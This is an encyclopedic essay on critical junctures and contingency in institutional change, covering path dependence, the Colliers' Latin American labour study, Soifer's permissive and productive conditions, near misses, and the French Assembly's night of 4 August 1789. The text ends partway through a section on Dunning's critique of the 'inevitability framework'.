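# Critical junctures and contingency in institutional change

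## What a critical juncture is and where the idea came from

A critical juncture is a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a lasting outcome. The term comes from political science, where scholars use it to explain why otherwise similar countries end up with different party systems, labour laws or constitutions, and why the differences survive for decades. The outcomes they study are institutions, which are lasting sets of rules, formal or informal, that shape what political actors can and will do. In his handbook chapter *Critical Junctures*, Giovanni Capoccia uses "institution" to cover organizations, formal rules and public policies, as well as larger arrangements such as political regimes.

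The idea of a critical juncture belongs to historical institutionalism, the school of political science that explains institutions by the timing and sequence of past events. Many of its members use a model in which institutions stay much the same for long stretches, and once in a while the economic, cultural and organizational constraints on political action loosen for a short time. David Collier and Gerardo Munck (2022), in their *Introduction* to a volume on the subject, trace this model, which is older than the school, to the sociologist Max Weber, who wrote of historical "switchmen" setting the tracks along which later action runs. The model does not fit cases where groups amend or reinterpret a rule piece by piece until it works quite differently, and Capoccia accepts that critical junctures play no part in explaining that kind of change.

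Social scientists call a process path dependent when early steps make later departures from the same course harder or less likely. For example, once most drivers in a country keep right, every other driver has a strong reason to keep right too, and switching sides later would mean moving all the traffic at once. Economists call this mechanism increasing returns, because each additional driver who keeps right increases the benefit of keeping right. The lasting outcome, here the keep-right rule, is called the legacy.

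To explain how a rule about which side of the road to drive on could start, the economist W. Brian Arthur imagined an island where all the cars arrive at about the same time and small accidents, such as a dog running into the road, determine the side. Capoccia and R. Daniel Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, reply that the actual history had more to do with power. After some years of uncertainty in France, Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests carried it to Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany and beyond, where drivers followed a decision someone else had made. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore focus more on the decisions of influential people (leaders, officials, judges) than on the random small events of the economists' model.

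### From European parties to Latin American unions

Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan's *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments* (1967) was the first comparative study built on the idea. Lipset and Rokkan looked to a few "crucial junctures" far back in each nation's history to explain why the democracies of Western Europe had such different parties. Most of their account concerns two upheavals. The National Revolution, which France set off, turned the nation-building centre against culturally distinct provinces, and the state against the Church. The Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain, turned landowners against industrial entrepreneurs, and workers against employers. Each of these four conflicts is a cleavage, a deep social division around which parties may form. Conflict between workers and employers produced working-class parties in every European country,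 while the division between town and country produced distinct agrarian parties in the Nordic countries but rarely in France, Italy or Spain.

Lipset and Rokkan also described how a division can last after the conflict that caused it has ended. State and Church fought above all over who would educate children. The religious parties that emerged from this conflict built their own schools, youth movements, trade unions, sports clubs and newspapers, which kept their supporters away from rival appeals. Dutch society was divided into three such networks of organizations (Catholic, orthodox Protestant and secular) for close to a century.

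From this, Lipset and Rokkan concluded that, with a few significant exceptions, the party systems of the 1960s still reflected the cleavages of the 1920s. *Party systems and voter alignments* (2017) presents this claim under its usual name, the freezing hypothesis. Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks (2024) point out in *How does the education cleavage stack up against classic cleavages* that the belief in more or less frozen party systems later proved wrong. Capoccia and Kelemen criticize Lipset and Rokkan for mentioning decisions at the crucial junctures but leaving little room for anyone to have decided otherwise.

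A generation later, Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier (1991) turned the idea into a general framework in *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, the framework chapter of their book *Shaping the Political Arena*. They defined critical junctures as periods of significant change that typically take different forms in different countries and are hypothesized to leave different legacies. They studied how eight Latin American states brought labour movements into politics, and set out a sequence that Collier and Munck (2017) later restated in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, with the Latin American study as the running example.

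The sequence starts from antecedent conditions, meaning the state of the economy, society and politics before the critical juncture. These are the baseline for judging what changed. In Latin America, one important condition was rural elites' control over labor in the countryside and their influence within the state. In some countries that control was weakening and peasants were mobilizing, while in others it remained firm.

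These conditions produce a cleavage or crisis, which triggers the juncture. In this case, the trigger was class conflict in the cities and in modern export enclaves such as mines. Workers organized, many of their organizations turned radical, and several countries went through insurrectional strikes. This led to a long debate on the "social question" of how to accommodate the newly organized workers.

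The Colliers call the juncture the incorporation period, the first sustained and at least partly successful attempt by a state to support and shape an institutionalized labour movement. Governments legalized unions and created a system of industrial relations, and unions formed lasting ties with political parties. In some countries an authoritarian regime did this to control and demobilize workers, while in others reformers under a more democratic regime mobilized workers as political supporters. Dating the period took judgement, because some specialists would start it in Argentina in the 1930s, before Juan Perón, and Peru saw notable state initiatives towards labour in 1919 and 1920. The Colliers considered both episodes but excluded them from the incorporation period.

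The legacy often developed indirectly. A move to the left during incorporation might provoke an authoritarian reaction, and then a return to the centre under a new democratic government, before relations among unions, parties and the state settled. The Colliers therefore separate the mechanisms that produce a legacy from those that reproduce it afterwards. In their cases the legacy consisted of the parties to which unions were attached, whether those parties could win elections, and whether they would be allowed to govern. Collier and Munck read even the chronic instability of Argentine politics from the 1950s to the 1970s as a stable legacy, because it followed a regular pattern that resulted from the place of Peronism in the country's politics.

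The framework comes with two cautions. First, a pattern may persist because its cause is still operating, in which case it is not a legacy. Workers in isolated mines and oilfields were prone to strike year after year, so in countries with many such enclaves, labour militancy might be due partly to the enclaves and less to how incorporation happened. Second, every legacy ends, as the Colliers themselves insisted. Kenneth Roberts, a political scientist who taught the book to graduate students in 1994, recalls that the seminar vigorously debated whether the legacies it describes, among them populism and state-led development, had already ended.

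### The definition, part by part

Under the Colliers' definition, a period counts as a critical juncture largely because of what came after it. Capoccia and Kelemen shifted the emphasis to what people can do during the period. For them, a critical juncture is a "relatively short" period when agents' choices have a "substantially heightened probability" of making a difference to the outcome of interest.

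*Relatively short* means short compared with the process that the juncture starts. A decade can be a juncture for an outcome observed a century later, but not for one observed the following year. Absolute length also matters, because the longer a period lasts, the more likely it is that old constraints return or new ones form. This raises doubts about some of the classic cases. The Colliers' junctures lasted between nine and twenty-three years, and Capoccia and Kelemen suspect that it is misleading to speak of a moment of choice over such a span.

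*Heightened probability* also means higher than in the years before and after, which rules out some plainly important events. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can rely on in national courts, and that it overrides conflicting national law. These rulings are fundamental to the European legal order. However, the Court had a lasting interest in extending European law and a steady flow of cases that allowed it to do so. Capoccia and Kelemen argue that if it had not ruled this way in 1963 and 1964, it might well have done so later, so its choices in those two years were not unusually likely to affect the outcome. The argument is plausible, though it rests on a guess about what the judges would have done. The same test excludes slow pressures that build for decades until something gives way. Such a process has a tipping point, but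 the outcome becomes steadily more likely over time, and there is no short phase in which a decision is especially likely to change it.

*Agents' choices* are the decisions of people, as opposed to impersonal conditions such as the class structure or the price of coffee. The agents need not be prominent or foresee the effects of their choices. Capoccia and Kelemen's best example is Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community. The article lets national courts refer questions of European law to the Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official suggested it during the negotiations, and the member governments did not anticipate its effect. National judges, private litigants and the Court then found the procedure useful, and their use of it helped turn a set of treaties into something close to a constitution. Choices can even produce outcomes that nobody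 wanted. Capoccia cites research by Stathis Kalyvas on Europe's confessional parties, which emerged from the moves that the Catholic Church and conservative politicians each made against anticlerical liberals, although both opposed the formation of such parties.

The *outcome of interest* is whatever the researcher has set out to explain, and it need not be a change. If reformers narrowly fail to replace an institution, their opponents' choices affected the outcome as much as a victory for reform would have. Capoccia and Kelemen call such a period a near miss and count it as a critical juncture. Collier and Munck do not, because they require both institutional innovation and an enduring legacy. Under their definition, researchers have to wait, perhaps for decades, before applying the label, whereas under Capoccia and Kelemen's, evidence about the options open at the time can support it much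 sooner.

The definition leaves open why constraints loosen (the permissive conditions) and what then determines the outcome (the productive conditions). Scholars disagree about whether a juncture must be contingent, meaning that the same prior conditions could have led to a different outcome.

### Always a juncture for some institution

Under Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, a period is a critical juncture only for a particular institution, which may be as small as a single party or trade union or as large as a regime. Calling it one also requires naming an outcome, so that the outcome's probability during the period can be compared with its probability in the years before and after. People often leave out both when they call a year or an upheaval a critical juncture.

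There is also an empirical reason, which is that institutions in the same country do not all become easier to change at the same time. A crisis can remake a country's party system without changing its type of regime, and a single institution can reach a critical juncture in otherwise calm years. The Great Depression was as severe a shock as any in the period the Colliers studied, yet they concluded that it did not directly contribute to the political dynamics they were tracing. It may still have been a critical juncture for other institutions in the same countries.

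For similar reasons, Collier and Munck warn against giving a shock and a juncture the same name. In their example, the attacks of 11 September 2001 were the shock, and the candidate for a juncture is the period of innovation in the American legal system that followed, as the political scientist Sidney Tarrow argues. Anyone who speaks of "the 9/11 critical juncture" confuses the two and assumes that a big enough shock must bring lasting institutional change, which the Depression case gives reason to doubt.

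### Friedman's claim about prepared ideas

If choices made during a brief critical juncture can last for decades, it matters where the options come from. In the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, his 1962 case for free markets, the economist Milton Friedman argued that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas already "lying around". This is the prepared-ideas thesis. Friedman did not think that books of principle had won many people over, but he thought they could "keep options open until circumstances make change necessary". He compared two American presidential elections. Barry Goldwater lost overwhelmingly in 1964, and Ronald Reagan won overwhelmingly in 1980 with what Friedman considered essentially the same programme. Friedman attributed the difference to inflation and high taxes.

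Friedman's thesis appeals to people who draft policy for future use. Like critical juncture theory, it expects long periods in which little can change and short ones in which much can. But the two seem to differ over what happens in the short periods. For Capoccia and Kelemen, the range of plausible choices widens, and the decisions of a few powerful people can send an institution in any of several directions, including back to where it was. If Friedman is right, much of the result was settled years earlier by which proposals people wrote down. A historian who agreed with him would start with pamphlets written twenty years before the crisis rather than the meetings held during it.

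Capoccia accepts that prior conditions limit the options but holds that actors have real choices within those limits. This brings the positions closer without reconciling them, since the limits might leave a dozen workable options or only one. Friedman's own example does not settle the matter either, because the same programme was available in both 1964 and 1980, so its availability cannot explain why it lost the first time and won the second. Testing the thesis would require knowing which proposals existed when a crisis began, and whether the people in charge adopted one of them or improvised.

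## How constraints loosen and what then produces change

On Friedman's account, inflation and high taxes had made voters willing to abandon existing policy by 1980, and Reagan's programme then gave policy its new direction. The political scientist Hillel David Soifer built a theory of critical junctures on a similar distinction. In *What is a Critical Juncture?* (2009), he objected that scholars often used the concept without working out its causal logic, and he proposed separating the conditions that make a large change possible from those that determine which change occurs. He kept this argument in *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures* (2010), which was published as a journal article in 2012.

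### Permissive and productive conditions

Permissive conditions loosen constraints, so people's decisions or chance have more effect than usual, and countries that were once alike may diverge. Permissive conditions do not favour any particular course. Productive conditions operate while the constraints are loose and shape the initial outcomes on which the countries come to differ.

Imai (2015), in *The Ontological Development of Historical Institutionalist / Comparative Historical Analysis Approaches*, explains that a critical juncture begins when permissive conditions appear and ends when they lapse, because the usual constraints then apply again. Change occurs only if a productive condition also acts during that period. Soifer adds that something must reinforce the new differences after the juncture ends. Otherwise, the old arrangements may return and the juncture leaves no legacy.

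In the Colliers' study of Latin America, one of Soifer's examples, the permissive condition was the rise of the labour movement. After its strikes, the oligarchs who ran these states could no longer ignore organized labour. What replaced the old way of governing depended on how they responded, which was the productive condition. In Imai's summary, where the oligarchs legalized unions, workers did not turn radical and a polarized party system developed. Where they sought the labour movement's support in elections, a more unified party system emerged. Countries that fell between these patterns suffered political deadlock or social conflict.

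The example shows why it helps to keep the conditions apart. Labour movements arose in all the countries, so their rise cannot explain why the party systems came out differently. The oligarchs' responses can explain the differences, but they cannot explain why the question came up when it did. (The responses had causes of their own, among them the oligarchs' hold on the countryside, which other scholars call a critical antecedent.)

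Either condition can occur without the other, which gives four combinations.

| Permissive condition | Productive condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Critical juncture: cases set off on different courses |
| Present | Absent | Constraints loosen, but no new course follows |
| Absent | Present | Incremental change is possible within the existing constraints |
| Absent | Absent | The institution continues as before |

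According to Imai, constraints may loosen without a critical juncture following, either because the people in a position to choose make no decision or because nobody is in such a position.

The political scientist Dan Slater's account of Indonesia under Suharto is a good illustration of incremental change. Suharto at first relied on the army. Over time he built up a ruling party, Golkar, in the legislature and set the party and the army against each other. He thus turned collective rule by officers into his own personal rule, while the outward form of the regime hardly changed. Slater does not trace the result to any single decisive moment.

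Other cases are harder to classify. James Mahoney traced the later regimes of five Central American countries to choices about farming that political elites made during the liberal reforms of the nineteenth century. Where governments reformed landholding radically and pushed peasants aside, the state became centralized and militarized, and military dictatorship followed. Where reform was gradual and peasants kept some protection, the country did not need an oversized army, and democracy developed. In a third group, foreign intervention cut the reforms short, and traditional dictatorship survived along with the traditional farm economy. Soifer's definitions allow two readings of this third group, and a researcher has to argue for one of them. Constraints may have loosened without the productive condition being present, or the intervention may itself have been the productive condition, since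 it determined the outcome.

Imai states that each condition in the scheme is necessary for a juncture and that together they are sufficient. The conditions are not necessary for the resulting institution, because a country may arrive at a similar one by small steps. Researchers can also use the scheme to choose which cases to compare. Comparing junctures with openings that led nowhere brings in cases where things might have gone differently, and comparing them with incremental change helps explain why some institutions change in jumps and others gradually.

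*The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* holds that a single event may both enable an outcome and generate it. Japan's defeat in 1945, for example, ended the power of the country's military leadership and brought in an American occupation whose officials drafted a new constitution. "The war caused the constitution" is therefore true in both senses. To learn whether another constitution was possible, an analyst has to look at the occupation officials' decisions, not at the defeat.

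### What can loosen constraints

*The Critical Juncture Concept's Evolving Capacity to Explain Policy Change* (Hogan, 2019) reviews several accounts of how an opening for change arises. The most familiar cause is economic collapse. Stephan Haggard studied the American Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, a turning point in the country's trade policy, and argued that the Depression had called existing institutions into question. The Depression had no such direct effect on the labour politics that the Colliers studied, so an economic collapse counts as a permissive condition only if it discredits or disables something specific.

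War and unrest can lead to change by conveying information. Gretchen Casper and Michelle Taylor, who studied authoritarian regimes, argued that anything from a strike to a war may signal to potential challengers that the regime has weakened. Many people may have wanted a new political system for years but kept quiet because they thought the government was too strong. They act when the event leads them to think it is weaker.

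Constraints also loosen when a dominant coalition loses its hold on power. Geoffrey Garrett and Peter Lange argued that a landslide election can create a critical juncture by giving the winners an overwhelming mandate. Their case was British policy towards trade unions under Margaret Thatcher's government in the early 1980s. A large enough shift in who can block whom can create this kind of opening without a war or natural disaster.

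Slow pressure is harder to classify, because Capoccia and Kelemen do not count tipping points as junctures. Soifer's distinction helps show when that exclusion is right. The Latin American labour movement also grew over years, and eventually governments had to respond to it, but they could still choose how. A slow cause can therefore open a juncture if it wears down the old arrangement and leaves more than one replacement possible. If it pushes towards a single replacement, the moment when the old arrangement gives way is only a tipping point.

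### Shocks from outside and causes from within

Most of these accounts begin with an event outside the institution. Hogan argues that this habit held the theory back. Early historical institutionalists assumed that a policy would continue until a strong enough outside force deflected it. Once they had found a war or a depression, they saw little need to ask whether the institution had already been weakening by itself, or what happened during the juncture. James March and Johan Olsen argued similarly in 2005 that to assume structures persist unless something external disturbs them is to underestimate the sources of change within and between institutions.

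Institutions can weaken without a shock, and public pensions are an example. Kathleen Thelen and her colleagues call it drift when rules stay the same while circumstances change, as when a population ages and a public pension scheme suits it less and less. They call it layering when reformers add new rules without removing the old ones, as when they introduce a voluntary private pension on top of the public one. Either process can go on for decades without a critical juncture. It can also make one more likely, because people who rely on private pensions have less reason to defend the public scheme against proposals to replace it. A modest shock may then be enough to bring about change, and a historian who looked only at the shock would overestimate its importance.

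Whether a cause is external or internal depends partly on which institution the researcher is studying, so the researcher has to define that institution's boundaries first. The labour movement challenged the oligarchs' governments from outside, but it was a product of the economy as a whole, since many of its members worked in the export industries on which the economy depended.

Shocks are poor predictors of major change. Hogan observes that continuity or incremental change follows most crises, as one would expect from Soifer's scheme if productive conditions are often missing. Much of the later literature has tried to identify those conditions. Discursive institutionalism, a younger school that explains change through ideas and how people communicate them, offers one answer. Its leading figure, Vivien Schmidt, distinguishes coordinative discourse, in which officials and experts develop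 a policy, from communicative discourse, in which politicians present it to the public. Hogan thinks attention to both can explain why similar shocks have different results. In one country a group may agree on a plan and persuade voters to accept it, while in another the experts never agree, or nobody can persuade voters to accept their plan.

This is plausible, but it blurs the line between Soifer's conditions. Capoccia and Kelemen include ideology among the constraints that normally limit political action. If officials lose faith in an existing policy, a constraint loosens, and the idea they adopt instead helps determine the outcome. An analyst who credits "ideas" with a change should therefore say whether they discredited the old policy, supplied the new one, or both.

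### Near misses

Capoccia and Kelemen's view that a juncture need not end in change follows from their definition of loosened constraints. If several outcomes are possible for a time, the old institution may recover. Suppose two governments face the same crisis with the same options, and one institution falls while the other survives. A definition that required change would count only the first case as a juncture, solely because of how it ended.

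Leaving out cases where institutions survived a crisis also biases research. Suppose a scholar studies only the democracies that broke down between the world wars and finds that every one had a severe economic slump and a growing extremist party. Both will look like causes of breakdown, even though democracies that survived may have had them too. Capoccia avoided this problem in his research on interwar Europe by including democracies that survived their crises as well as ones that collapsed. Capoccia and Kelemen say the comparison gave firmer evidence about which decisions mattered, because governing elites in several of the surviving democracies took steps that were important in preventing collapse.

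These survivors do not fit neatly into Soifer's scheme. The regime did not change, but by Capoccia's account the governing elites' decisions affected the outcome. It therefore seems better to say that a productive condition was present and favoured the existing regime than to treat these cases as openings without one. The combination "permissive condition only" is then limited to cases where the opening passed and nobody used it, even to defend the regime.

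The wider definition also has a drawback, because disappointed reformers will be tempted to describe any defeat as a near miss. Capoccia and Kelemen guard against this by requiring that change was possible and plausible, and that decision-makers considered it before rejecting it. Butterfield (2014) asks in *Riding the Third Rail* whether a failed American reform meets this standard. George W. Bush won re-election in 2004, and his party held 55 of the 100 seats in the Senate and just over 53 per cent of those in the House. He then made an overhaul of Social Security, the public old-age pension, a central part of his domestic programme, but Congress never seriously debated any element of it.

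Butterfield allows that one could call this a near miss, but concludes that constraints built into the institution doomed the reform. If that is right, it was not a near miss, because the constraints had not loosened even though the proposal had a powerful sponsor. Not even incremental change followed. The episode also limits what one can infer from Garrett and Lange's argument about landslides. A government with a clear majority may still face voters who will punish it for changing their pensions, and Butterfield cites research by Giuliano Bonoli suggesting that governments with concentrated power pay more attention to that risk. The failed 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy needs the same scrutiny before anyone counts it as a near miss.

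### Recognizing an opening without relying on the result

This assumes that researchers can tell when constraints have loosened. If their only evidence is that the institution changed, the argument is circular, because they infer the loosening from the change and then use it to explain the change.

Hogan partly addressed this difficulty in 2006 by proposing that the change in a critical juncture must be significant, swift and enduring. He reasoned that researchers can recognize a juncture only if they can also recognize what is not one. His criteria exclude some cases, such as the Colliers' incorporation period in Peru, which lasted 23 years and looks to Hogan like incremental change. Researchers must still use their knowledge of the subject to decide what counts as significant or swift in their own field.

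However, his criteria classify only changes that happened, so they exclude near misses, when change was possible but did not occur. It also takes years to learn whether a change has endured, so the criteria are little help to someone asking whether recent AI incidents have loosened constraints on governments.

Capoccia and Kelemen instead look for evidence about the options decision-makers had. They recommend adding foresight to the historian's usual hindsight, which means reconstructing what decision-makers could have done, as things stood at the time, and what would probably have followed. Records make this less speculative, because officials often leave as many about the proposals they discussed and dropped as about those they adopted.

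Their model is *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power*, the historian Henry Ashby Turner's study of Germany in January 1933. Turner argues that a return to full democracy was no longer possible by then, but that a military regime was still a real alternative to a Nazi one. The decision lay with about a dozen people. Turner asked whether they had any freedom or were being directed by powerful interests behind the scenes. After working through documents that were largely unavailable to earlier historians, he concluded that they had been free to follow their own preferences. He also gave reasons to think that a different decision would have lasted: the army could control public order, many in the military were hostile to Hitler, and the Nazi party was losing votes.

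None of this evidence depends on Hitler's appointment on 30 January. The army would have been just as strong, and the Nazi vote would still have fallen, if President Hindenburg had chosen someone else. So this kind of argument is not circular, at least in showing that constraints had loosened. Hindsight did influence the choice of month, because historians study January 1933 for how it ended. There may have been other months when just as much was possible but nothing changed.

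Comparison can correct for this. If similar countries go through similar crises, one government may do what another only considered, so researchers can observe a result they would otherwise have to imagine. They can also select cases by the crisis rather than the outcome, for example by studying every democracy that faced a rising fascist party. Capoccia and Kelemen warn, however, that crises at different dates are not independent of one another. Politicians who faced a fascist party later could have known what had happened in countries that faced one earlier, and a democracy may have survived because its leaders had seen another one fall and acted differently.

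## What it means to call an outcome contingent

Many historians would call Hitler's appointment in January 1933 contingent if, as Turner argues, the men who chose him could have chosen otherwise. Others use the word for outcomes that depended on luck, or that nobody could have foreseen. Schedler complained in *Mapping Contingency* (2007) that both the concept's meaning and what it refers to are unclear. The confusion matters because an outcome can be contingent in one sense but not another.

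### Four meanings of the word

In the simplest sense, an outcome is contingent if it is subject to chance. *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures* (Dunning 2017) uses the term this way, for outcomes that are possible or even probable, yet uncertain. A contingent outcome can therefore be likely. If a government had a nine in ten chance of surviving a crisis and did survive, its survival was still contingent in this sense.

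Capoccia and Kelemen call an outcome contingent when it depended on a free choice, meaning that people had more than one workable option and earlier conditions did not settle which they would take. Such a choice need not be random. For example, a historian can explain Hitler's appointment by President Hindenburg's reasons for making it and still maintain that Hindenburg could have appointed someone else.

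In a third sense, an outcome is contingent when it results from the meeting of separate causal chains. *Contingency and explanation* (2017) describes historical events as the result of several causal influences that came together at a particular time and could have been otherwise. Each chain may be easy to explain, but that does not explain why they met. One example is the French Estates-General of 1789, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners. Elster (2007), in *The night of August 4, 1789*, relates that Louis XVI convened it at Versailles, 13 kilometres from Paris, rather than in a more distant town because he did not want anything to interfere with his hunting. The unrest in Paris had separate causes, but the King's choice of Versailles left the deputies within reach of crowds that could threaten them.

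The last meaning concerns what social scientists know. *Path dependence in historical sociology* (Mahoney 2000) counts an event as contingent if existing theory could not have predicted it. This covers decisions that depended on a particular individual and events too specific for general theories to address. Such an event may still have had ordinary causes. A better theory could also make it less contingent, even though the past would be the same.

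*Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* sorts uses of "contingency" into three classes. It dismisses one as irrelevant to social science and argues that calling an outcome contingent in either of the other two senses means claiming that no hidden factor determined it. Such a claim is hard to establish, since historians can rarely rule out a cause that left no record. Mahoney's criterion seems to avoid this difficulty, because an event can be contingent in his sense even if a hidden factor determined it.

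### Thouret's resignation

An episode from the French Revolution shows how far the meanings of "contingent" diverge. On 1 August 1789 the deputies of the National Assembly voted for a president by secret ballot, and the moderate Thouret beat the radical Sieyès by 406 votes to 402. Thouret then stepped down. The deputies replaced him with Le Chapelier, the candidate who best suited the Breton Club, a group of radical deputies. On 4 August Le Chapelier presided over the session that abolished feudalism. According to Elster, he ignored demands that the Assembly follow its own rules against hasty decisions, whereas Thouret would certainly have tried to slow things down. Whether it was contingent that Le Chapelier was in the chair depends on which meaning is used.

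Chance played some part in the vote, since Sieyès would have won if three of Thouret's supporters had voted for him instead. Thouret's resignation owed little to chance, because he had a motive to resign in every explanation that Elster reports.

Whether Thouret had a free choice depends on his motive. The most common explanation is that Parisian radicals threatened to kill him because he had voted in June against the commoners declaring themselves the National Assembly. If so, he had little choice. His biographer thought instead that he refused to owe the office to the nobility and upper clergy. The Comte de Ferrières, who left memoirs of the Revolution, wrote that Thouret wanted to spare the Assembly a violent division. On either of the last two accounts, he could have stayed.

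The test of separate causal chains also depends on disputed facts. If Thouret withdrew out of scruple, his withdrawal and the radicals' plans for 4 August had different origins and coincided by chance. But Ferrières also claimed that the radicals had spread rumours against Thouret because they feared he would not go along with their plans. If he was right, the change of president and the session that followed both resulted from a single plan and did not coincide by chance.

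On any of these accounts, the outcome is clearly contingent only by Mahoney's criterion, because no theory of revolution could have predicted who would preside over the Assembly that week. However, almost any detail of a revolution is too specific for theory to predict. Finding out whether people could have acted differently requires evidence about their motives and options, such as Turner looked for in the case of January 1933.

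### The night of 4 August 1789

The session is the main case in the sociologist Ivan Ermakoff's article "The Structure of Contingency" (2015). Ermakoff argues that when each member of a group is waiting to see what the others will do, a single act can sway them all. He discussed the case again in *Abdication and political collapse*, an essay for the online encyclopaedia Politika.

In July, peasants in several provinces had attacked castles and burned property records. The Assembly first responded with repression, and its session on 4 August opened at eight in the evening with the reading of a decree to restore order. The vicomte de Noailles then moved to abolish feudal rights and let peasants buy out the dues they owed their lords, and the duc d'Aiguillon seconded him. Three commoners followed with fierce speeches against feudal abuses, which angered nobles in the chamber. Another deputy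 tried to bring the debate back to the decree.

The duc de Châtelet then stood up, approved the two nobles' motions, and gave up all feudal rights over his own lands. Other nobles immediately did the same or proposed abolishing further privileges. Members of the clergy gave up their tithes, and representatives of towns and provinces their special rights. When the session closed at about half past two in the morning, the legal basis of a society of privileged orders was gone. Condorcet recorded that the duc de Biron laughed afterwards and asked whether anyone knew what they had done.

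Ermakoff's explanation starts from the position of a noble deputy just before Châtelet spoke. Anyone who takes a stand alone in such a situation, whether to resist or to give way, risks blame or reprisals, so most members want to do whatever the group does. A few will act regardless of the others, but the rest wait for a signal. While they wait, the group has no settled position.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter formalized this kind of chain reaction in 1978 by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose ten nobles have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first gives up his rights unprompted, the second follows him, the third follows those two, and so on until all ten have given up their rights. If the second noble's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first still acts but nobody follows. This change raises the average threshold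 only from 4.5 to 4.6, but it reduces the number of nobles who give up their rights from ten to one.

Anyone who knew all the thresholds could predict both results, so this alone shows only that such outcomes are hard to foresee. Ermakoff's argument goes further, because his deputies are looking to one another for a decision that none of them has made. Each will do what he expects the rest to do, so the situation has two equilibria, one in which all renounce their rights and one in which all resist. Knowing what every deputy wanted would not be enough to predict which one occurs, so the outcome can depend on who speaks first and what he says.

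Ermakoff calls it sequential alignment when people follow others who have already committed themselves. If nobody moves first, members try to anticipate what the group will do. They may sound one another out in private, or they may use what Ermakoff calls tacit alignment, guessing how colleagues will react to a public event that everyone knows about.

The same reasoning helps with a harder case, the vote of 23 March 1933 that gave Hitler power to legislate without parliament. The Social Democrats cast all 94 of their votes against the bill, while the Catholic Centre Party, which was in less danger, voted for it. This is hard to reconcile with the many accounts that attribute the result to Nazi violence. The Centre's deputies also knew what Hitler wanted, since their chairman, Ludwig Kaas, had warned of a Nazi dictatorship a month earlier. Several of them opposed the bill in the party's meeting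 that afternoon. Kaas told his colleagues that the responsibility of casting an isolated vote was too heavy for anyone to bear. In Politika, Ermakoff takes this as evidence that the deputies wanted above all to act together, and that their unanimity does not show that they agreed.

The psychologist Gustave Le Bon and the sociologist Émile Durkheim offered a rival explanation of 4 August, that collective enthusiasm swept the deputies along. One deputy sent the chair a note begging him to close the session because nobody was in control of himself. Ermakoff replies that the nobles were first indignant and then hesitant, and that the joy came only after Châtelet had spoken. Enthusiasm therefore cannot explain how the renunciations began, though it may explain why they went so far.

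The possibility that the events of the night of 4 August 1789 were planned is a more serious challenge to Ermakoff's account. Elster writes that the Breton Club orchestrated them. He also considers the unanimity spurious, partly because deputies did not want radicals or journalists to notice them opposing the decrees. According to Elster, the leading orator Mirabeau stayed away because he anticipated how the night would go. If Mirabeau could foresee the result, the nobles' reaction was less open than Ermakoff suggests.

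The two accounts conflict less if one specifies what was contingent. Some concession to the peasants seems to have been likely whoever spoke, because bad news from the provinces peaked around 28 July and again around 2 August. The speed and extent of the nobles' surrender are more plausibly contingent. The Breton Club could arrange for a motion and a helpful president, but the indignation on the noble benches suggests that it could not count on the response. Evidence that the club had also arranged Châtelet's statement would greatly weaken Ermakoff's case.

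The decrees closely matched demands in the lists of grievances that electoral assemblies across France had drawn up for the Estates-General. Friedman would recognize these as ideas lying around, but their availability does not explain why the nobles accepted them that night.

### Whether a juncture has to be contingent

Capoccia and Kelemen consider contingency the key characteristic of a critical juncture. They complained that scholars of path dependence paid little attention to the junctures that supposedly started the paths. The argument for their position is that if earlier conditions had already fixed the outcome, decisions made during a juncture would only transmit the effect of those conditions. A historian could then explain the result without mentioning the decisions, and it would be odd to call the period critical. The political scientist Robert Kaufman likewise considers demonstrating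 that actions were contingent central to identifying a juncture.

In *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*, Collier and Munck (2022) instead treat the extent of contingency as a variable that researchers should investigate case by case. Several contributors to their volume also argue against making contingent choice part of the definition of a critical juncture. In an earlier essay, Collier and Munck cite Dan Slater and Erica Simmons, who proposed critical antecedents as a counterweight to definitions based on contingency. Slater and Simmons argue that earlier conditions affect both the options people face during a juncture and the outcomes that follow.

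James Robinson treats the colonization of the Americas as a shock and the creation of colonial institutions as the critical juncture that followed. He explains the differences between these institutions by conditions on both sides of the Atlantic. Britain had a constitutional monarchy while Spain and Portugal were absolutist, and indigenous peoples differed in how densely they lived and how they were organized. He waits until the end to speculate about what individuals might have changed. Few people would deny that this was a turning point, but a definition of critical junctures that required a large element of free choice might exclude it.

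Contingency can also be a finding. Latin American countries all came under pressure to liberalize their markets in the 1980s and 1990s. In Roberts's account, which Dunning summarizes, the parties in office when the pressure was greatest were there partly by an accident of timing. Centre-left or populist parties carried out the reforms in Venezuela, Ecuador, Bolivia and Argentina. These parties could no longer offer voters a clear alternative, which left room for more extreme challengers on the left. Conservatives led the reforms in Brazil, Chile and Uruguay, where the established left could channel opposition to the reforms and party competition stabilized. Economic pressure and the electoral calendar were separate causal chains, and Roberts had to study each country to find out how they intersected.

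The two camps disagree less than the debate suggests. Capoccia and Kelemen's definition does not require choices to be uncaused, though Collier and Munck attribute that belief to their opponents, and Capoccia accepts that earlier conditions limit the options. The camps still disagree about cases in which major, lasting change occurred but nobody could plausibly have chosen otherwise. Collier and Munck count these as critical junctures, but Capoccia and Kelemen do not. It seems better to investigate contingency than to assume it, provided that researchers report what they find. Otherwise a reader who learns that a period was a critical juncture will not know whether anyone could have changed the result.

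### Dunning's warning about inevitability

An investigation of this kind is possible only if a past event can have been more or less likely, which some methodologists deny. In a 2008 article, Mahoney wrote that the real probability of an outcome in a single case is always 1 or 0, because the outcome either happens or does not. On this view, studies of individual cases should look only for necessary causes, without which the outcome would not have occurred, and sufficient causes, which guarantee it. Dunning calls this the "inevitability framework".

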